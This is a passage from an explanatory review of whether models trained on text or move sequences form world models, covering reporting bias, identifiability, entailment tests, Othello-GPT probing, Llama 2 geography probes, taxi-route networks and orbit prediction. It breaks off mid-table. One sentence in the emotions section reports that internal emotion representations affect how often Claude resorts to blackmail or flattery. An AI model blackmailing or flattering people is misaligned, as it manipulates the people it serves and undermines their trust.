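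This is good evidence for the omission claim, but it comes from captions, which contain very little detail. A caption's writer can leave out nearly everything because the reader can already see the picture. Assembly instructions and driving directions, however, are full of "left of" and "before" because their readers need that information.

The stronger models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, did much better on the same questions. Qwen2-VL scored 98% on the spatial questions. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on those and 97% on the temporal ones, but only 65% on negation, where people scored 100%. The developers haven't disclosed their training data, so we can't tell whether these models worked around the bias or the developers filled the gap with other data.

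Having a model write the captions does not reliably supply the missing details. GPT-4 wrote much of the training text for a model called LLaVA-1.5 and was instructed to mention counts and positions. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of the examples, but the researchers estimated that only 6.0% correctly counted something in the image. Some captions put an object on the left that was on the right.

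### Two worlds with the same text

More text of the same kind also can't distinguish between two worlds that would produce exactly the same text. This is the ambiguity claim, and the technical term for its opposite is identifiability. A hidden structure is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the data's distribution would determine it, apart from stated relabellings.

Two invented bakeries show how identifiability can fail. Each keeps a log that records only whether the day's bread sold out. At one bakery, a single baker works every day and sells out half the time. At the other, the owner tosses a coin each morning to choose between two bakers, one of whom sells out on 80% of her days and the other on 20% of his. The second bakery therefore also sells out half the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5), and in both logs each day's entry is independent of the others. Neither more entries nor a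 better model would reveal how many bakers there are, because both descriptions predict the log equally well.

A slightly more detailed log distinguishes the two. Suppose each bakery sells a morning batch and an afternoon batch, and each batch sells out with the usual probability for that day's baker. Both batches sell out on 25% of days with one baker and 34% with two, because a good baker's batches tend to sell out together.

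Even then, other pairs of bakers would produce the same figures. For example, one baker could work 64% of the days and sell out 72.5% of the time, while the other sells out 10% of the time. If we know there are at most two bakers, a log of three batches a day would be enough to determine how often each one works and each one's sell-out rate. We still couldn't tell which of them to call the first baker, but the definition allows this harmless relabelling.

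Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, make the ambiguity claim about language in general. They treat text as a lossy projection of the world's states. Because different states can lead to similar sentences, they argue, recovering from text how the world changes is "fundamentally under-determined", and more data may not fix this unless the learner has suitable inductive biases. They are right about the one-batch log, but their premise doesn't establish the general conclusion, because ambiguity in single sentences matters only if it remains when a learner combines many of them. Either baker can produce any entry in the three-batch log too, yet the log as a whole still identifies the baker.

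### What assertions can settle

Nobody can list all the worlds that might have produced the internet, so the theorems concern simplified languages. The starting point was a 2020 argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. One of their examples was a system that tries to learn what a programming language does by reading code without running it.

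An obvious objection is that programmers write tests. A line that sets x to 3 may come just before one asserting that x equals 3, and programmers generally expect their assertions to be true. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked whether assertions are enough to recover what the code means.

The imaginary learner has generous access. For any two expressions and any context, it can query whether the expressions have the same value there. After a finite number of queries, it must store a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot make queries, must then use two stored representations to decide whether the expressions are equal in a given context. This separation resembles training a model and then using it.

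Assertions are enough if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, uses assertions to check whether each one has the same value as the expression, and stores the position of the first that does. Two expressions then get the same number exactly when they have the same value. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself.

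If values can depend on context, assertions may not be enough. The counterexample is a family of languages, each with a hidden number m that may be infinite. Every program contains a number n and a function that checks whether n is less than m. The learner has to work out when this check is equivalent to "true". After any finite number of queries, there is a largest n that it has tried. If the answer was "true" every time, m might be infinite or just above that largest n. The learner will store the same representation in both cases, so in one of them it will be wrong about larger numbers.

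The proof depends on an unlimited range of numbers and a standard that permits no errors. If n has a maximum, Merrill and colleagues note, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. Without a maximum, even running the programs would not help, because any finite number of runs would leave m undetermined. The obstacle is the general one of drawing a conclusion about infinitely many cases from finitely many, and a learner with eyes and hands faces it too. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural language, but they expect English to be harder than code because what a sentence refers to can depend on the state of the world as well as on the surrounding words.

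### Reading entailment off the probabilities

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more favourable result about a different part of meaning in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is, as "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". They asked whether someone could recover such relations from the probabilities of texts alone.

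Suppose speakers choose true sentences at random. Then x entails y exactly when a speaker who has said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. If there were a situation in which x was true and y false, a speaker in it could repeat x but could not say y, so overall y would be less likely to follow x than a repetition of x.

Real speakers aren't like that, so Merrill and colleagues also considered Gricean speakers, who prefer sentences that give their listener new information and avoid long ones. For them, x entails y exactly when

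p(x, then y) / p(x, then end) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then end)

where "end" means that the text stops. The equation holds when saying y after x is just as redundant as saying y twice. A model that perfectly matched the writing of Gricean speakers would therefore contain every entailment between their sentences, even if nobody had ever stated one.

A perfect model would be hard to obtain. Merrill and colleagues estimated that applying the test by counting would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for sentences of up to four words, roughly as many as OpenAI used for its 2020 model GPT-3. For sentences of ten words, it would take about 10¹⁷. A model that generalises from similar sentences may need far less text. In a toy language with three possible worlds, even a very simple model of this kind did better than raw counts.

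They also proved a general theorem that a relation between meanings is identifiable, or recoverable from text probabilities, if and only if any two candidate systems of meaning that disagree about the relation would give some text different probabilities. They consider this condition uncontroversial, since what sentences mean surely affects which ones people say. But the theorem assumes that we already know how speakers get from meanings to words. Without that knowledge, a learner might explain the same text by pairing different meanings with different habits of speech. The proof also provides no method for recovering the relation, and there may not be a computable one.

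This dependence on speakers mattered in practice. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the entailment test to real language models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama, on standard sets of sentence pairs. On most sets the test detected entailment well above chance, and it tended to work better on models that predicted text better. However, the models gave entailed sentences a higher score than the others, the opposite of what would be expected from Gricean speakers, who should rarely state what they have already implied.

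The researchers suspected that the theory was wrong about people. They looked through books, news, reviews and Wikipedia for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. These made up 0.24% to 1.88% of the text, far more than speakers who avoid redundancy would produce. Some repeated a point for emphasis, like a reviewer's complaint that the fruit in his beer was "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up or drew a conclusion. The models' own errors could also have caused the reversal. It didn't occur everywhere, and the original test worked better for sentences built with "and" and "or".

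This result partly supports and partly undermines the omission claim. People write down more of the obvious than the theory of reporting bias suggests, at least when it completes an argument, and models learn something from ordinary training about which statements follow from which. But anyone who had used the theory to infer entailment from a model would have got most answers backwards.

*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) later found that models also rely on a cruder cue, word frequency. The models judged entailment more accurately when frequencies favoured the right answer than when they were uninformative or favoured the wrong one. Fine-tuning on entailment examples made the models more sensitive to frequency.

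### Recovering the concepts behind a text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove the most ambitious positive result of this kind, because it concerns the network's representations as well as its probabilities. In their account of text, hidden concepts such as topic and sentiment generate everything that people write. Each concept has a limited number of possible values, and the concepts can influence one another in any way. If c is a combination of values, x the text so far and y the next token, then

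p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

summed over every combination. Liu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a network that has learned to predict y perfectly will represent x as approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

The square brackets stand for a list with one entry per combination of concepts. Each entry is the logarithm of the probability that an ideal reader of x would give to that combination. A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers, so the representation is a linear transformation of the ideal reader's log-probabilities, plus a constant. Shai and colleagues found similar belief states in small transformers.

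One mild condition is that the network's output weights differ enough from token to token, which a randomly initialised network almost always satisfies. A more demanding condition is that, for a selected set of tokens, swapping one for another barely changes the reader's beliefs about the concepts, whether or not the reader has seen the context. That is plausible for "a" and "the", but not for "alive" and "dead" at the end of a medical report. The set needs one more token than the representation has dimensions, which means thousands of tokens in a large model.

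The most important condition here is that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts. Liu and colleagues present this as a relaxation, since earlier theorems required text to determine the concepts exactly. Still, the condition largely contradicts the omission and ambiguity claims. If text leaves the concepts largely undetermined, the approximation no longer follows. The theorem also takes the true concepts as given and relates the representation to them, so it doesn't rule out another set of concepts that would have generated the same text.

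"Up to a linear transformation" is also a weaker guarantee than it may sound. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, so the list of beliefs has over a million entries, while a representation has only thousands of numbers. Different beliefs can therefore have the same representation, so it isn't always possible to recover the beliefs from the representation.

Liu and colleagues tested the theorem's consequences on simulated data and on existing models. In the simulations, a linear classifier recovered the hidden concepts more accurately when the network saw more variables for the same number of concepts, that is, when the records left less out. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, they tested 27 concepts using pairs of words that differed in a single respect. The direction that separated the words in a pair lined up with the weights of a classifier trained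 to detect that concept much more than with the weights for the other 26. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the classifiers learned from the same pairs that supplied the directions. The concepts were also things that words display openly, such as gender or whether a word is English or French, rather than things that writers leave out, such as how hard to push a door.

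## World states found inside models trained on sequences

To test whether a network infers a state that its records never mention, researchers need a world whose exact state they know at every moment. Board games provide one, because a list of moves determines the position without describing the board.

People use the term "world model" for findings of very different strength, so it helps to distinguish three tests. In the reading test, a probe tries to recover the state of the world from the network's representations. Success shows that the representations contain that information. In the editing test, researchers change the state represented inside the network and check whether the output becomes correct for the new state. If it does, the network uses the information. In the transfer test, the network has to use the same state on a task it wasn't trained on.

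*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives a more formal definition, which requires the network to compute its output using a simplified state of the world. For example, the control network of a robot vacuum cleaner might turn camera images of a living room into motor commands. It uses a world model if it computes the robot's position on a floor plan from the images, then uses that position to compute the commands. The definition also requires that the state not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. If the floor plan were printed in one corner of the camera image, finding it inside the network would not meet this requirement.

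### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times during a game, but the list of moves does not record these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The model started from random weights, so nothing indicated which squares were neighbours or that there was a board. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation alone does not explain this accuracy, because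 a network trained without games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes, which only weight and add the numbers in a representation, were wrong at least 20% of the time. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the low error on Othello-GPT came mostly from what the model had learned in training, rather than from the probe working out the board by itself from traces of the moves.

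*Emergent World Representations* describes an editing test on a network trained on Othello moves. The network's internal representations were adjusted, layer after layer, until the probe's output changed for one square, such as from a white disc to a black one. Such a change alters which moves are legal. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, the test compared those with the network's ten most probable moves and counted the mismatches. After the edit, there were 0.12 mismatches per case on average, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before it.

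Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach, and there the edits left an average of only 0.06 mismatches. These cases are the best evidence in the experiment, because the network could not have learned what to play on such boards from any game in its training data, and a list of habits learned from real positions would not have covered them.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of by colour. Linear probes were right about 75% of the time with the old labels and 99.6% with the new ones. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rule is the same for both, so colour itself does not help it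 predict. A probe may therefore fail even when the network contains the information, because the researchers' labels do not match how the network represents it.

The new labels also made editing much simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added one fixed list of numbers to the representation at each layer. This left 0.10 mismatches per case, about as few as the earlier, more elaborate method left. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 mismatches.

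Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay a 60-move game one move at a time. It has to compute the board from the whole list of moves at once, and some of its attention heads attend only to the current player's moves while others attend only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that a linear probe can recover the board even from a network with a single layer, so passing this test evidently doesn't require a long chain of computation.

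Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and it did so more often as the game went on. Late in a game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the network's model of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, leaving 0.11 mismatches. The network seems to have both a model of the board and a simpler way to find legal moves without it.

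The Othello experiment is evidence against the shortcut claim, at least in its strong form. It provides little evidence about omission or ambiguity, though, because the game records contain no errors and leave nothing out, and the 20 million games cover the rules thoroughly.

Li and colleagues trained their other network on less ideal records, about 112,000 games between people, most of them from championship play. Its top choice of move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares. One possible reason for these errors is that the network had far fewer games to learn from. Another is that experts play good moves, so many legal moves hardly ever appear in their games, much as obvious facts hardly ever appear in captions. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

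*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves that networks trained on several tasks recover the hidden variables behind their data if they favour functions of a certain simple kind. The result is also sensitive to the network's design, so it gives only conditional reassurance about other worlds.

### Other models, and a warning from chess

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, ICLR 2025) repeated the Othello training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model's top choice of move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, the rate was between 34% and 77%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, so the skill didn't come from text about the game.

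The models did much worse when asked for two moves in a row. Even those trained on all the random games made errors 3% to 6% of the time, and those trained on games between people made errors 22% to 37% of the time. If each move had an independent error risk of less than 0.1%, two moves would include an error less than 0.2% of the time. A model that had fully mastered the rules would not become so much less accurate when asked for a second move.

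Yuan and Søgaard also wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes, so they looked for a linear transformation that would turn one model's representations into another's. They found similarities of 69% to 97%, which they take as strong support for the idea that all the models learned the board. The support is weaker than that, because two models that had learned the same shortcut would also match. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games. The closest match, at 97%, was between versions of Bart and Mistral that each chose an illegal move about a third of the time, so what they had in common was not a reliable grasp of the rules.

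The reading and editing tests can give very different results. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) examined networks trained on sequences of chess moves. The same representation fed both the probe for the board and the part of the network that predicts the next move. The researchers compared the change in the representation that would alter the probe's answer with the change that would alter the prediction. The two directions were almost at right angles, so a change in the board that the probe reported would hardly affect the predicted move. This remained true when the researchers had trained the network and the probe together to try to improve the network's play. The probe's board also tended to be more accurate than the network's predicted move.

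Those chess networks contained information about the board that they apparently did not use, which is what critics of probes had warned about. But the measurement covers only the last representation before the output. A network could have used that information in earlier layers, where Li and colleagues began their edits, and no longer needed it by the last one.

### Maps and dates in Llama 2

Geography is a less artificial case. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama 2 models. They trained a linear probe on some of the places to predict latitude and longitude from the representation at the last token of each name, then tested it on the rest. They did the same for dates, including the death years of 37,539 historical figures.

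The results below are for the largest model, which has 70 billion adjustable numbers. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for always guessing the average.

| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.75 |

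Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could have learned where each country is from the true coordinates used to train it. To test this, they left a whole country out of the probe's training. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put nearer to the true spot. The average score rose from 7% to 16%, where guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the geometry comes from the model.

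They also edited a neuron that responded to release dates in the smallest Llama 2 model. Fixing its output at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. This shows that the model uses some information about dates, but the test covered only one neuron and three examples, compared with thousands of edits in Othello.

A model's representations also depend on context, so one probe result describes them in only one context. Putting ten random tokens before a name made the probes clearly worse. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* that telling a text-only model to "see" a caption moved its representations closer to those of an image model.

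### A map without a network

The most serious challenge to the Llama 2 results came from a much simpler method, static word vectors. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, calculated from which other words appear near it, and it doesn't change with the context in which the word is used. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) averaged the static vectors of the words in each of Gurnee and Tegmark's place and person names, then fitted the same kind of probe. The averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for the smallest Llama 2 model.

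Part of that gap arises because a word has the same vector whatever it refers to, so Paris in Texas and Paris in France share one. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors calculated for individual Wikipedia articles. These reached 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for dates, compared with about 0.89 and 0.82 for Llama 2 on the same items. Llama 2 was much more precise about places, with a typical error of 760 kilometres, compared with 2,450 for the article vectors.

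A high R² is also easy to get, since always guessing the middle of the correct country would score 0.96. Within countries, Llama 2's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23, though the correlations for the averaged word vectors were hardly more than 0.05. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

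He also looked at which words carried the information, and found some that were related to longitude without mentioning it. Places farther east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while places farther west had vectors closer to those of the names of American universities.

### Why word counts contain geography

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out why such maps appear. They start from how strongly two words i and j are associated in text:

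association(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability that the two words appear near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word. The result is positive when the words appear together more often than they would by chance. Common methods for making word vectors in effect compress a table of these numbers for every pair of words.

For the months of the year, the association depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are. May and June are about as closely associated as October and November. Each month must therefore be near its neighbours on both sides, including December and January, which is impossible on a line but easy on a circle. If x is a month's place in the year, running from −1 to 1, the first two numbers in its vector are proportional to

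a₁ cos(πx) and a₁ sin(πx)

which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The following pairs go round two, three and more times a year, with amplitudes

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ measures how far the association extends in time. If σ is 1, for example, the first amplitude is about 1.9 times the second, so the circle dominates.

Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and places on a map form slow waves in two dimensions. A linear probe can approximate a straight scale of years or latitudes by adding a few of these waves together. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model.

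They then deleted from the table every association between one month and another. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which is also a verb). The other words had preserved it. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round, so two winter months get similar vectors even if they never appear together. In the researchers' model, each word has a peak time tᵢ, and the time of year t raises or lowers its probability:

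P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is largest at the word's peak and averages zero over the year. Averaging over t shows that the association between two words depends only on the gap between their peaks. With thousands of seasonal words in the table, losing the 144 entries for pairs of months makes little difference. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

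This makes the Llama 2 map weaker evidence about Llama 2. A good probe score doesn't show that the network built anything beyond what is already in word counts, and by the 2025 definition, a state that follows trivially from the data isn't a world model. Gurnee and Tegmark presented "superficial statistics" and representations of the real world as rival explanations, but the reading test can't distinguish between them.

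But the same work greatly weakens the omission claim. Few sentences give a town's coordinates, yet the town's position affects which languages, crops, wars and football clubs appear near its name. The statistics reflect the map because people were writing about a world laid out that way. As with the months, deleting the direct statements leaves most of the information in place. A model can therefore learn about the world by learning the statistics of text, at least for facts that affect as much writing as season and location do, though how hard to push a particular door affects far fewer words.

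The derivation also makes the missing continents harder to interpret. If a model stores position as waves, a linear probe fitted to one part of the world will give wrong positions elsewhere even when the stored map is good, just as a straight line fitted to part of a wave soon leaves it. Barenholtz's result shows that a map extending to unseen continents has not been demonstrated, but a more suitable probe might find one.

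### Unnamed emotions in a newer model

Barenholtz also discusses a 2026 study of a newer model than Llama 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Sofroniew and colleagues could tell from the model's representations which emotion a story's character was feeling, although the stories were written under instructions not to use the emotion's name or its synonyms. An unnamed emotion is a hidden state that affects the text, like the weather in the umbrella log.

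A story that never names an emotion can still contain words associated with it. If a man faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, those words are enough to suggest desperation. Using averaged word vectors, Barenholtz identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of similar stories about 12 emotions, compared with 8% for random guessing. The reading test is therefore no more decisive for Claude than for Llama 2. However, Sofroniew and colleagues also report that these representations influence what Claude does, including how often it uses blackmail or flattery. Word vectors can't explain that influence, or why swapping belief states in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models shifted the predictions in experiments by Balcells and colleagues.

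### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) ran something close to a transfer test. They gave five cities, including Paris, Tokyo and Lagos, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to predict distances and compass directions between these and known cities, using about 5,000 examples for each renamed city. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't identify a renamed city from a close neighbour, and added noise to the distances.

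Each example gives one distance, which places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one. A second circle usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which of them is the city. When asked afterwards what City 50337 was, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose the local food, with foods from neighbouring countries as the other options, it put 57% of its probability on the right one. It had never trained on either kind of question, and it wrote out no reasoning before answering.

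Models given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, essentially failed, so the fine-tuned model had evidently combined the evidence during training. In a similar experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on single flips of biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with reasonable confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. After fine-tuning, the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave identified the right coin in 22 of 24 runs. Both experiments are evidence against the omission claim, since the models stated facts that none of the fine-tuning examples contained.

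The model may not have done any triangulation, though. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on a lot of text about Paris and could presumably estimate its distance from Sydney. The easiest way to lower the loss on City 50337 may have been to make its representation resemble that of Paris. This would involve less geometry than triangulation, but distance, name and cuisine would still have to depend on a shared representation. No probe of Llama 2 had shown that kind of dependence.

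The ability was also unreliable. The model's distance estimates became worse for cities within 2,000 kilometres, a range for which it had no examples, and it did poorly at identifying a mixture of two unnamed mathematical functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both. Treutlein and colleagues had also built their data so that thousands of examples gave evidence of one hidden fact, whereas hints in ordinary text are scattered among irrelevant material. Success in one domain doesn't carry over to others. Othello networks did well with edited boards but have done much less well on a stricter transfer test called the inductive bias probe.

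## Accurate prediction with the wrong laws

The researchers who devised the inductive bias probe had earlier tested whether a network could learn Manhattan's street plan from taxi rides. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each ride in the training data consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The rides contained no coordinates, so a network could learn the layout only from the order of the directions.

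They trained separate transformers on shortest paths, on shortest paths with the street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and on random walks. All of them did very well by the usual measures. Their first choice of turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and at least 96% of their complete routes were valid. The transformer trained on shortest paths found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. A probe could recover the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

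### Two routes to the same corner

Predicting a legal next turn is weak evidence that a model has learned a map, because many places allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game like Connect Four, played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

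Their own test uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two states differ, some sequence of moves, possibly a long one, is legal from only one of them. The moves that are legal from a given state don't depend on how the system got there. For example, a taxi with a given destination has the same possible continuations from a corner whether it got there directly or by going round the block.

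This led to two scores, compression and distinction. Compression tested whether the network accepted the same continuations after two routes to the same corner, where accepting a turn meant giving it a probability above 1%. Distinction tested whether, after routes to different corners, the network recognised the continuations that only one of the corners allowed. A perfect map would score 1 on both.

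| Training rides | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 51% |

For the last column, the researchers gave each turn the network chose a 75% chance of being replaced with the legal turn it had rated least likely. Much rarer detours were enough to disrupt the network trained on shortest paths. A 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut the share of its routes that were valid from 99% to 66%, and a 10% chance cut it to 6%.

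The researchers also reconstructed a street map from journeys that the random-walk network generated between 6,400 pairs of points. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers above the real ones. The researchers then randomly mislabelled turns in correct journeys, matching the network's error rate. These journeys produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan, so the researchers concluded that the network's faulty map could not be explained by occasional errors alone.

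### The map inside the taxi network

That conclusion now looks wrong for the random-walk network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in its representations. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the representations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. For 99.4%, they could recover exactly which turns were legal. They also changed the represented position to a corner next to the destination. For 94% of intersections, the network then chose, in more than half of the trials, the turn that led from the new corner to the destination.

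The network makes errors because it confuses one intersection with another. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in about 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for a different one can be stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only there. The signal is weakest late in a ride that is still far from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the test. Random mislabelling could not reproduce these errors, because they are concentrated in particular situations.

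When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct corner after every turn, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network represented the correct shared corner after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. The errors in those 94 pairs arose later, during the long continuation.

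Longer training also helps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained an ordinary transformer on the random walks for six passes instead of one. The transformer reached a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of its routes were valid when random legal turns replaced three quarters of its choices, compared with 74% in the original study. Training the network to predict its own next representation as well as the next turn raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

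Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy in the network trained on shortest paths, and 17.1% in the one trained on shortest paths with altered street lengths. The shortcut claim seems to be right about these two networks. A shortest path never doubles back, so many legal sequences of turns never appear in the records. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games scored well on both measures and one trained on championship games scored badly. But the street data also included 91 million random walks, compared with 2.9 million shortest paths and 31 million altered ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of record from that of the amount.

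### The inductive bias probe

People who understand how something works can learn a new fact about it from a few examples, because they know which differences matter. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based their next test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa compares the simplest world in the test to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves, and a listener who hears only the calls has to work out where the frog is.

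The researchers first trained a network to predict the next call. They then gave each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and made a dataset of 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the pad where the frog ended up. They fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the network on this dataset and recorded its answers for new sequences. They did this 100 times with different labels. A frog that starts on the first pad ends on the second after either "right, right, left" or "right, stay, stay". A network that tracks the frog should therefore give both sequences the same answer, whatever the labels are.

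Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) the fine-tuned network's answer. The two measures are

R-IB = E[ same(m(x), m(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ same(m(x), m(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

where "same" is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over pairs of sequences and over the small datasets. In words, R-IB is how often sequences that lead to the same state get the same answer, and D-IB is how often sequences that lead to different states get different answers. A network that always gave the same answer would do perfectly on R-IB but fail on D-IB. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

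With two or three pads, the networks scored well. With five, a transformer's top-rated move was always legal, but it scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.92.

The Othello result is more surprising. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no training before the small datasets scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to play legal moves did not make the network more likely to use the board when learning something new. The trained network tended to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. Its D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves.

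This does not prove that the network had no representation of the board, for two reasons. First, training on games helped a great deal when the tasks were more natural and there was more data. Of the transformers fine-tuned to identify which colour had more discs, the one trained on games was right 96% of the time and the one without that training 75%. Second, the probe gives every board an arbitrary label. A network that stores a board square by square would naturally give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc, which would worsen its D-IB score. The taxi network also gives similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns, yet it can tell nearly all of them apart.

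### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which made accurate predictions possible. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for tides and the paths of cannonballs. The best-known experiment in the 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would get from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's.

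Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. The model's R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. Its one-step-ahead error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and described the results using symbolic regression, which searches for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

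| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
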